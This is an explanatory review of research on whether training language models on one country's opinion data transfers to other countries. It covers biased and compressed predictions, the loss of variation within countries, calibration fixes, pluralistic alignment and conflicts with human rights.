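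Training on Korean raised the Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi raised the Korean score by the same amount. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, although China and Korea share a Confucian tradition. Lee and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on similar language structure rather than similar culture, since Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence.

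The study tested one small model in six languages, so its results are weak evidence. The untrained model did worst in Korean and Hindi, which left those languages the most room to improve. That can't explain why training in Hindi raised the Korean score more than training in Chinese did, but the difference was only 1.3 points and may be noise. If transfer depended on how close two languages are, training in a language should help most in that same language, yet training in English or Chinese lowered the model's score in the language it was trained in. The task also limits what the study can show about culture. The correct answer depends on the character's values, so a model can improve by reasoning more carefully without learning what Koreans or Indians believe.

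### The cost of bringing languages together

Developers sometimes try to make a model represent different languages more similarly, so that it can use in Korean what it learns in English. Researchers call this cross-lingual alignment, which is different from opinion alignment. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured its benefits and drawbacks by applying four methods to Gemma 3 12B and testing the model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

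One test used general-knowledge questions, which have the same right answer in every language. The other used local questions, such as which number to call in an emergency, whose answers depend on where the user lives. The researchers removed the country from the local questions, so the language was the only clue.

All four methods improved general knowledge on average, by between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points, but made local answers worse, by up to 3.4 points. Han and colleagues call such losses cultural erasure. As training went on, the models more often gave the American or British answer to a question in another language.

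Some of the lost knowledge was still in the model. The researchers averaged the difference between its hidden states for questions with and without the country named, which gave a direction that means roughly "answer for this place". Adding that direction to the hidden states as the model answered improved its local answers. This worked best in a later layer, while steering towards English improved general knowledge most in an earlier one, so the researchers could apply both and improve both scores. However, this recovered only part of the lost knowledge, and the most strongly aligned models responded least.

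These are facts, but the same trade-off may well apply to opinions. The more closely a model ties its languages together, the more an improvement in English will carry over to its other languages, but the less a question in Korean will prompt specifically Korean answers. Naming the country in the prompt should restore some of that specificity.

### The explanations compared

The evidence is best for a shared answer pattern and weakest for closeness.

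| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches a shared answer pattern | Gains survive the swapped-country control | About half to nine tenths of the gain survives. Some of that may be knowledge of opinions that most countries share. |
| Training draws out knowledge of other countries | Gains appear mainly in steered answers | Models hold relevant knowledge, and training can teach them to use it for countries left out. The direct evidence is about customs, and no study has tested opinion training on one country this way. |
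| Opinions are largely independent of language | Training in one language moves answers in all of them | English training moved political answers almost equally in five Western languages. The language of the prompt still affects answers. |
| Transfer follows closeness of culture or language | Gains are largest in similar countries or languages | Correlations with cultural similarity are weak and inconsistent, and American examples helped with Arab customs as much as Arab ones did. Neither study measured opinion distributions. |

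## How data from one culture biases predictions for others

Training on one country's data can also make predictions for other countries worse. This can happen in four ways:

- The average shifts towards the source country. A model trained on American answers might predict that most Indians oppose military rule because most Americans do.
- Differences between countries shrink. The model might correctly predict that Egyptians are more religious than Swedes but make the gap far too small.
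- Spread within a country disappears. The model might give every Kenyan the same answer to a question on which Kenyans disagree.
- The source country's questions and categories decide what researchers measure. An American questionnaire is likely to cover gun control and leave out caste.

An average score can improve while any of these gets worse. In this invented example, a model trained on American answers predicts what percentage of people in four countries support a policy.

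| Country | Actual support | Predicted before training | Predicted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 54 | 68 |
| Canada | 66 | 52 | 66 |
| Germany | 62 | 50 | 64 |
| Egypt | 30 | 40 | 60 |

The average error falls from 13 points to 8.5 because three of the four countries hold similar views. But the prediction for Egypt moves 20 points towards American opinion. The predicted gap between the United States and Egypt shrinks from 14 points to 8, although the real gap is 40.

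A model can score higher on predicting individual answers by understating how much those answers vary. If 60 per cent of a country's people say yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everyone is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers yes for a random 60 per cent of people matches the country's split but is right only 52 per cent of the time. Scores also cover only the questions in the survey, so removing a question on which countries differ can raise the average score.

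### Predictions that lean towards the source country

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models built specifically for Indian users match Indian opinion better than American opinion. It compared six of these models with five general ones on 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that Indians and Americans answer substantially differently. The study read the models' answers from token probabilities, averaged over up to 24 orders of the options.

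Their measure compares a model's similarity to each country, where similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

[Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

The numerator is negative if the model is closer to American opinion. Dividing by the distance between the two countries makes questions comparable, because a model has more room to lean one way when the countries are further apart. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. A model that copies the American answers scores −1, and one that copies the Indian answers scores 1. A score of 0 means only that the model is equally close to both countries, which can happen even if it matches neither.

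Three of the six Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, leaned significantly towards American opinion, with Sarvam-M scoring about −0.22. The other three scored close to 0, and none leaned significantly towards India. The paper's summary, that models built for India match American culture better, is therefore true of only half of them on these questions. Telling the Indian models to answer as an average person in India moved their scores by only 0.02 on average, and asking in Hindi moved them by only 0.06.

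One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 per cent of people said it would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad", which only 63 per cent of Americans chose. Its answer is closer to American than to Indian opinion, but far more one-sided than either.

American survey results are a useful baseline, with an average similarity to Indian opinion of 0.48. Four of the Indian models scored higher (0.54 to 0.61), while Sarvam-M (0.44) and Krutrim-2 (0.35) scored lower. The baseline is easy to beat because the researchers chose questions on which the two countries disagree. Some of the four may also have scored well just by spreading their answers evenly. Gajendra, for instance, scored 0.61 for both countries. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, however, the United States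 was closer to India than any of the Indian models were by default.

A model can lean towards the United States even when the target is another Western country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores cultures on six dimensions. Five of the models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. When the prompt named France, all eight were closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a total of 60 points from the American profile across the six dimensions and 209 from the French one. Overall, naming France moved the models further from France. Hofstede's formulas multiply differences in the answers, so these distances look larger than the differences themselves. A change of half a point in one average answer can shift a dimension by 20 points.

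### Whether the base model or later data is to blame

Four of the Indian models derive from general models in the same study, so their scores show what changed.

| General model → Indian model | Similarity to India | Similarity to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
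| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

All four Indian models match Indian opinion better than the general models do, but they also match American opinion better. Similarly, in the advertising study, training on American data raised scores around the world. In both cases, the models may mainly have become less overconfident. The comparison between the Indian and general models is imperfect because Agarwal and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of each general model, while the Indian developers often started from the version before instruction tuning.

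Sarvam-M kept the general model's lean almost unchanged, while the other three lost most or all of it. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that pretraining text, written mostly by Western internet users, outweighs the small amount of Indian data added later. But the added data could have the same lean, since the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated much of it from English.

American English dominates both pretraining and post-training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that American spellings and words outnumbered the alternatives in all six pretraining collections and all 21 post-training datasets it examined. The American share was 76 per cent in instruction data and 83 to 87 per cent in data for chat, human feedback and safety. However, spelling is only a rough sign of whose opinions a text contains.

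Six of the seven base models that Bladon and Bent tested, including a Qwen model pretrained mainly on Chinese text, were nearly neutral between countries. This suggests that the shifts they found after post-training came from later training data, though they acknowledge that their multiple-choice test may have missed preferences in the base models.

Controlled experiments show that fine-tuning data can be enough to bias a model toward one cultural value. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each training run rewarded only one end. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that end on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training data.

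The training also made the models less and less able to answer from the opposite end when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched that end. Further training on identifying the matching answer restored much of their ability to answer from that end, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. So one-sided data could make a model worse at answering as people of another country would, even when the prompt names that country. Real survey data from the United States are less one-sided than the training data used here, because Americans disagree with one another.

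The base model and the later training data probably both contribute to the bias. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which also ran controlled experiments, found that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion already in the corpus. Whether further training could then remove a preference depended on the method and the mixture of opinions. If imbalances between countries are amplified in the same way, adding some Indian data to a mostly American mixture may have less effect than its share suggests.

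### Differences between countries that are too small

Four models understated the differences between 90 societies in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms, which is the best evidence of this effect. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party, and was rated from −2.5 to 2.5.

For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the real averages. A ratio of 1 means that the estimates vary as much as the real averages do. A separate correlation measures whether the model ranks the societies correctly.

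| Model | Size of differences between societies (ratio) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The models predicted fairly well which behaviours people within a society accept. But a model could do well on that measure by giving every society the same ratings, because many norms are similar everywhere. Average error is no better as a guide to cultural differences, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error of the four models and also the lowest correlation across societies.

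Problems with the survey explain little of the shortfall. Random error in the human averages makes real differences look slightly larger than they are, but correcting for it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The samples weren't nationally representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents were students. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its estimates with students' ratings, the correlation across societies was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 from the general prompt.

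Making the differences bigger doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In 16 societies, the researchers also prompted the models in the local survey's language. Claude's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, making the differences almost the right size, but its correlation across societies rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

Eriksson and colleagues say the shrinkage may occur because the models lack knowledge of particular societies or because the prompts fail to bring it out. The study doesn't show that data from one culture caused the shrinkage, but the results hint at an American starting point. When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings weren't especially close to Americans' real answers, which ranked between 4th and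 24th closest among the 90 societies. If a model starts from its own picture of Americans and adjusts too little for each country, all countries will look too similar.

### Disagreement that disappears within countries

Ziaei's test on World Values Survey respondents also measured the loss of spread, using 10,000 answers. Five of the twelve countries were WEIRD: Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other seven were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The models predicted each person's answer from a description of about 60 words covering age, gender, country, religion, trust and general values.

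For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a ratio of 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. Public versions of one model, from Llama 3.1 70B to Tülu 3, show where its answers lost variation.

| Training stage | Accuracy | Spread ratio, WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
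|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned version, then trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning cut the overall ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and barely improved accuracy. It also created a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest that the base model didn't have. Training on survey answers then made the model the most accurate in the study but lowered its overall ratio to 0.50. The ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria and 0.16 for Ethiopia, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the WEIRD countries.

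This survey training used 100,000 answers from all twelve countries, including Nigeria, so adding a country to the training data doesn't by itself prevent the loss of spread there.

Judged by accuracy alone, the model would instead seem to represent Nigerians better than Americans. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time for Nigerians and 53.1 per cent for Americans.

The most extreme case was a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the test, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also gave the same answer for every respondent, so chat training may already teach models to give the socially approved answer regardless of whom they are simulating.

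A model that gives its single best guess for each person inevitably loses some spread, because it predicts the same answer for two people with the same description even if their views differ. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor working from these descriptions would have a ratio of only about 0.31. The ideal for Nigeria was also 0.31, so the model's 0.11 reflects a failure to use the information it had. The ratios for Ethiopia and Kenya were also below their ideals. Those for the WEIRD countries were about twice their ideals, so much of the variety in their predicted answers must have had little basis in the descriptions.

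The size of the gap is less certain, because the test had only six questions. The British survey left out the question about wife-beating, for which the ratio was 0 everywhere else. If Britain also had a 0 on that question, its overall ratio would fall from 0.87 to about 0.73, still far above Nigeria's. The gap also depends on the model. For Qwen 3.5 9B it was never more than 0.08, and after supervised training on the survey the ratio was 0.68 for both groups of countries.

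### Questions and categories made elsewhere

Deciding which answers to count can suit one country better than another. On the question about military rule, 19 per cent of Indians refused to answer, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of Americans. If a researcher drops refusals, as Santurkar and colleagues did for their main score on American opinion, the share of Indians who favour military rule rises from 53 to 65 per cent. Dropping them barely changes the American figures, so a researcher who worked only with American data might not notice the problem.

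Some questions can't be asked everywhere. In Kuwait, the everyday-norms survey left out the items on kissing and flirting, and in Saudi Arabia it left out those on kissing. These omissions affected so few societies that they can hardly have changed the results of Eriksson and colleagues. But a benchmark that kept only questions acceptable in every country could lose many of the questions on which countries differ most.

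A category can also be informative in one country and misleading in another. Abels and colleagues gave models descriptions of people's values based on ten World Values Survey items. One item measures postmaterialism, which roughly means putting free speech and political participation ahead of order and stable prices. Including it strongly improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

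Training a model on opinions about one subject can also shift its opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. Its answers moved in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. The data were factually defensible and passed moderation, so a developer could easily miss the slant. Similarly, training on American opinions about taxes might push a model's predictions about crime toward American views, even for countries where opinions on the two subjects aren't linked as they are in America. The study didn't test this, since it used deliberately slanted data and made no predictions for other countries.

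### Attempts to restore the missing variety

In Ziaei's study, making the survey-trained model's answers more random did little to restore their spread. Raising the sampling temperature to 1, which means drawing answers from the model's probabilities, changed only 3.7 per cent of the answers and moved the model's ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The effect was small because the model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability.

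Ziaei then tried a mixture in which the survey-trained model answered for a random 95 per cent of the simulated people and Qwen 3.5 9B, without any survey training, answered for the rest. On 8,005 answers not used to choose this mixture, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62. It rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria and from 0.29 to 0.53 for Indonesia. Accuracy fell from 58.3 to 57.0 per cent, and the Wasserstein distance from the real distributions fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

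That is a modest success, and some of it may be noise. Qwen alone was right only 39 per cent of the time, and inserting random answers would also increase the spread. Replacing 5 per cent of the answers with random ones would show whether Qwen contributed anything beyond noise.

Asking for percentages had a larger effect. For a subset of the respondents, Ziaei had GPT-4o state a probability for each answer, then drew one answer from those probabilities. This raised GPT-4o's spread ratio from 0.61 to 1.34, so its answers varied too much, but it almost eliminated the gap between WEIRD countries and the rest. The distance from the real distributions fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Accuracy dropped by 12 points, but drawing answers at random lowers accuracy even when the distribution is perfect, so the drop matters less if the aim is to predict a population. Ziaei didn't try this method on the survey-trained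 model.

Abels and colleagues instead put more information about the population into the prompt. They sampled real respondents from the target country and turned each person's answers to the ten value items into sentences beginning with "You". The model then answered other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged its answer probabilities over the sample. They tested 12 models on ten countries, nine of them chosen because they lie at the edges of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

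These value personas predicted average answers better than a country name or a demographic description did for most combinations of model and country. The largest improvements were in countries that training data probably under-represent, such as Ghana. Once a persona described someone's values, adding their nationality helped only a little. However, the predicted answers still varied much less than people's, so the researchers added a calibration step:

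q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · e^(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is that option's number on the scale, and q_k is the adjusted probability. Raising T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly. On its own, this would usually pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale, so the method sets β to keep the average unchanged.

Suppose a model gives four options shares of 2, 90, 7 and 1 per cent, for an average of 2.07. Setting T to 3 without the correction would raise the average to 2.31. The correction keeps it at 2.07, with shares of 22, 55, 17 and 6 per cent.

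Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using the real answers to the other questions, and the calibrated distributions came much closer to the human ones. But calibration is designed to preserve the average, so it can't correct a prediction that leans towards American opinion. Only the personas can do that, and building them requires individual survey answers from the target country.

The method is therefore better suited to predicting answers to new questions in a country that already has survey data. Even there, a simpler method might work as well. A researcher could use data from other countries to estimate how the ten value items relate to the new question, then apply that relationship to the Ghanaian answers. The paper compares its personas only with other ways of prompting, so it doesn't show whether the language model improves on that estimate.

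## Whether predicting a culture's opinions is aligning with it

Surveying every country is expensive. A company whose American training data improved its model's predictions elsewhere might therefore be tempted to reason as follows:

1. A model trained on data from country A predicts opinion in country B.
2. A model that predicts a population's opinions is aligned with that population.
3. Therefore, developers don't need to consult people in B.

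Evidence for the first premise is mixed. Training on American ads raised average scores on global questions, and training on survey answers from 46 countries helped with countries left out of the training data. But Eriksson and colleagues found that models severely understate differences in everyday norms. Checking the predictions for B also requires surveying B. Success in other countries could justify some confidence without a survey, but that confidence would be weakest for a country unlike any that researchers have tested.

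The second premise is ambiguous. In survey research, "aligned" means only that two opinion distributions are close, so the premise is true by definition. For the conclusion, "aligned" must also mean that the model serves people in B by values they accept, and a model can fail to do that even if its opinion distribution is close to theirs.

### Predicting one set of values and advising by another

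A model could always predict the correct share of Indonesians who think adult children should live near their parents, yet advise an Indonesian user to live in whichever city is best for their career. Its alignment score for Indonesia would still be perfect on this question, because the score measures how well the model predicts opinions, not whether its advice reflects them.

*The Culture Within* found something similar, though for customs rather than opinions. When the prompt named a country, three models picked the locally documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87 per cent of the time, but their advice fitted it only 58 to 75 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate models' performance in open-ended use. But lucky guesses may explain much of the gap. A model that can identify the answer half the time and guesses otherwise will score 75 per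 cent on two options. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice scores to between 51 and 75 per cent, about the same as for advice.

Leaving out the country's name had a clearer effect. Without the name, the models' advice fitted customs in five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country narrowed the gap to 7–9 points. An Indonesian who doesn't mention Indonesia may therefore get advice suited to Australians or Americans, even from a model that can describe Indonesian customs well.

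Telling a model to advise people according to their survey answers might not solve the problem. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete a questionnaire about their general values and then rank the values that mattered in realistic situations. The order of a pair of values in participants' questionnaire answers matched the order in their situational rankings only about 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50.

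One reason is that people's priorities depend on the topic. On average across the four cultures, self-direction mattered more than conformity in decisions about one's own life, but less in questions of law and justice. The 53 per cent figure may be somewhat too low, because a language model sorted the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any sorting errors would tend to push the result towards chance.

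People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, the Singaporean out of concern for accuracy and the Chinese participant out of concern for public safety and social order. They might well disagree about an accurate report that could cause unrest, but a model that had learned only their answers would have no basis for predicting that. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes a similar problem in decisions made for organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's values.

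### How the style of interaction changes the score

How closely a model matches a country's opinions also depends on how people use the model. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) gave GPT-4o 72 two-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and told it to respond as someone from one of four countries would. GPT-4o gave only an option's number, reasoned before choosing, or wrote a reply for one of ten scenarios, such as a phone survey, a radio show or an editorial. GPT-4 then judged which side the longer replies took. The table gives Wasserstein scores for the three styles.

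| Country | Option only | Reasoning first | Scenarios | Scenario replies GPT-4 couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Having the model reason first raised every score by 0.05 to 0.08, but the confidence intervals overlap and the order of the countries stayed the same. The last column is more important because the scores exclude unclassifiable replies, which made up about a third of what the model wrote for the scenarios. Some of those replies may have been evasive, but others may have described both sides fairly, which is often what a user wants.

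GPT-4o also predicted opinions poorly in this test. With two options, the score is 1 minus the error in the predicted share for either option, so China's score of 0.60 means the predictions were off by an average of 40 percentage points. Predicting a 50-50 split on every question would have scored higher than every result in the table unless the real majorities averaged more than about 79 per cent. The study therefore can't show how much the style of interaction would matter for a model that predicts opinion well.

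Bravansky and colleagues conclude that developers should find out which values people consider relevant to a particular use, such as therapy or education, instead of relying on general surveys. That would require more consultation in country B.

### Minorities and changes of opinion

A model could match the majority in a country on every question and never express a minority view. Models fine-tuned on surveys tend to give less varied answers than people within a country do. Researchers will miss this loss of variety if they check only whether a model picks the most popular answer.

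Comparing whole distributions is better but can still hide serious errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows this with an invented example in which people choose three answers in shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model has dropped a view held by one person in ten.

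Errors about two groups can also cancel out, as in the earlier example of cultural conservatives and liberals, so a test using only national results can't detect them. Differences within a country can be large. Yao and colleagues found that value priorities differed nearly as much between demographic groups within a culture as between the four cultures (0.31 against 0.35 on their measure).

Even a model that is right about every group can become outdated. Suppose a corruption scandal in B halves trust in the police there but has no effect in A. New data from A would not reveal the change. Daryani and colleagues found that models' estimates of countries' values were typically several years out of date. Fresh survey answers from B would correct the model, but collecting them means consulting people in B, which is unnecessary according to the argument. If everyone had stopped surveying B because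 the predictions used to be good, nobody would notice the mistake.

Models may also reflect what people think their neighbours believe. Yao and colleagues asked participants about their own values and the values they thought their community held. The two differed somewhat, and when models simulated community members, their answers were closer to the perceived values in nearly all the cultures tested. Yao and colleagues suggest that such perceptions can lag behind people's real priorities, which would make models slower to reflect changes in those priorities.

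Researchers must therefore decide whether a model should match people's own values or what they consider typical or appropriate in their society. In the *PLURAL* study, Agarwal and colleagues asked raters which reply was more typical of their country and which was closer to their own values. They relied on the answers about typicality because they had too few raters to estimate national values from personal ones. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), the gap between what people would choose themselves and what they thought socially appropriate was modest overall, but its direction varied by country.

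### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Whether the second premise holds depends partly on what the model is for. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect diverse views:

- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to.
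- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the full range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.

Suppose 70 per cent of people in B think adult children should take in their ageing parents, and a user there asks whether to do so. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer yes to 70 per cent of such users and no to the rest, regardless of their circumstances. A steerably pluralistic model could answer from the user's religious or secular outlook, if it had that information. An Overton pluralistic model would explain the case for each choice.

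The first model would work well in place of a survey but would give bad advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, steerable pluralism for customisation and Overton pluralism for advice. But a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful views as often as people hold them, and steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision can give a weak position more prominence than it deserves.

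Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also make it match opinion less well. Sorensen and colleagues found that after chat training, Llama 2 13B's average Jensen–Shannon distance rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese opinion and from 0.37 to 0.53 for American opinion. But only the chat version is designed to answer users' questions, so its worse scores don't mean it gives worse advice.

Transfer experiments mainly test distributional pluralism, and sometimes steerability. In their review, Wu and Bodhwani found ten papers that tested distributional pluralism by country and seven that tested steerability, but none that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism by country. They propose two measures that such a test could use, coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the views supported in B that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views the model presents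 that people in B support. A model trained on American data might do well on validity but poorly on coverage if it left out a position that few Americans hold. Both measures require people in B to say which views they support.

So the second premise is most plausible when the aim is to simulate a population, because the researcher mostly wants the model to match that population's answers. It is much less plausible for a model that gives advice. Prediction still helps there, because a model that is badly wrong about what people in B value is unlikely to advise them well.

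### What a model ought to match

An alignment score describes a model. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluation should describe the values a model expresses without prescribing any. But the claim that people in country B need no say is about what developers ought to do, so a description alone can't support it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that facts about what people do or believe can't settle what is right, because people can be mistaken. Gabriel identifies three problems with relying on the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, including malicious ones. And people with few opportunities may adapt by wanting less.

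These objections apply directly to training on behavioural data such as ad records, and also to training on surveys. If women in B have never been able to attend university, for instance, few of them may say they want to. A model that matched their answers would be accurate but might discourage a girl who asked about applying.

Gabriel doesn't conclude that developers should find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and even someone who had found the truth couldn't convince everyone else, so building in a single doctrine would mean imposing it on those who reject it. The task is instead to choose principles fairly, and Gabriel considers three approaches:

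- Look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are a promising candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them.
- Ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which they don't know their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst off.
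- Combine people's actual views, for example through voting and public discussion.

A model that predicts opinion in B could help with the first approach by suggesting principles that people there might accept, but it can't replace voting. Even a perfect election forecast wouldn't give the predicted winner the right to take office without a vote. Gabriel distinguishes principles that are justified from those that people have actively endorsed, and argues that democratic endorsement can give decisions about AI a legitimacy they would otherwise lack.

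### Closeness to national opinion and human rights

If a country's majority holds a discriminatory view, matching that view may conflict with human rights. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) used World Values Survey questions to measure both agreement with national opinion and conflict with human rights in five models. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely it matched the country's answers, then compared that ranking with the countries' order on each of the five WEIRD characteristics, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

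Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. The table shows two of the five correlations and the share of answers judged to be violations.

| Model | Western | Democratic | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
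| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues see a trade-off between representing more cultures and respecting human rights. Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, were the least WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and had 2 to 4 points more violations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights than GPT-4.

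The other comparisons don't fit this pattern well. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD by both measures in the table, yet its rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's, and it did worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4's low rates may come more from its greater ability or safety training than from its closeness to Western opinion. The differences are also small. The survey has only a few hundred questions, so the largest gap under the Universal Declaration is about a dozen answers.

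The judgements are uncertain too. They agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of 150 answers, but violations are so rare that a judge that never found one would probably have been right about 86 per cent of the time. Some of the answers express discriminatory views, such as Llama 3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who can't father children is not a real man. But GPT-4 and BLOOM made a factual claim without endorsing the practice when they answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections.

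The survey answers are better evidence of a conflict. In New Zealand, 91 per cent of people said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 per cent in Tajikistan. A model that reproduced Tajik opinion exactly would give an answer other than "never justified" about three quarters of the time.

However, that is a problem only if the model repeats the opinions as its own. The same model could report Tajik opinion accurately to a researcher and tell a user that violence is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest building human rights principles into training. This could help a model do both, though they expect it to resolve the tension only partly. Separating prediction from endorsement therefore weakens both the trade-off and the second premise.

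### Shared values and the authority to decide

A universalist could still argue that a model trained on Americans can predict Kenyan opinions because Americans and Kenyans share many values. Schwartz and Bardi's finding that most nations rank broad values similarly offers some support. If the values are shared, it may matter little where the data came from, just as a vaccine tested in one country can protect people in another. Universalists only have to claim that people agree about the principles that should govern AI.

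Transfer can occur without shared values. For example, much of the improvement that Cao and colleagues found may have come from the model learning how people answer surveys. Shared values can also be mistaken. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

Pluralists, including critics who see the export of one country's values as a form of imperialism, object on different grounds that even when people in two countries agree, this doesn't give one country authority over the other. Canadians and Americans agree on a great deal, but that doesn't entitle the US Congress to make laws for Canada. If people in a country influence a model only through a company's predictions about them, they have no way to object when the predictions are wrong or no longer match their views. This concern has some basis in how AI ethics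 has developed. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles in which Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

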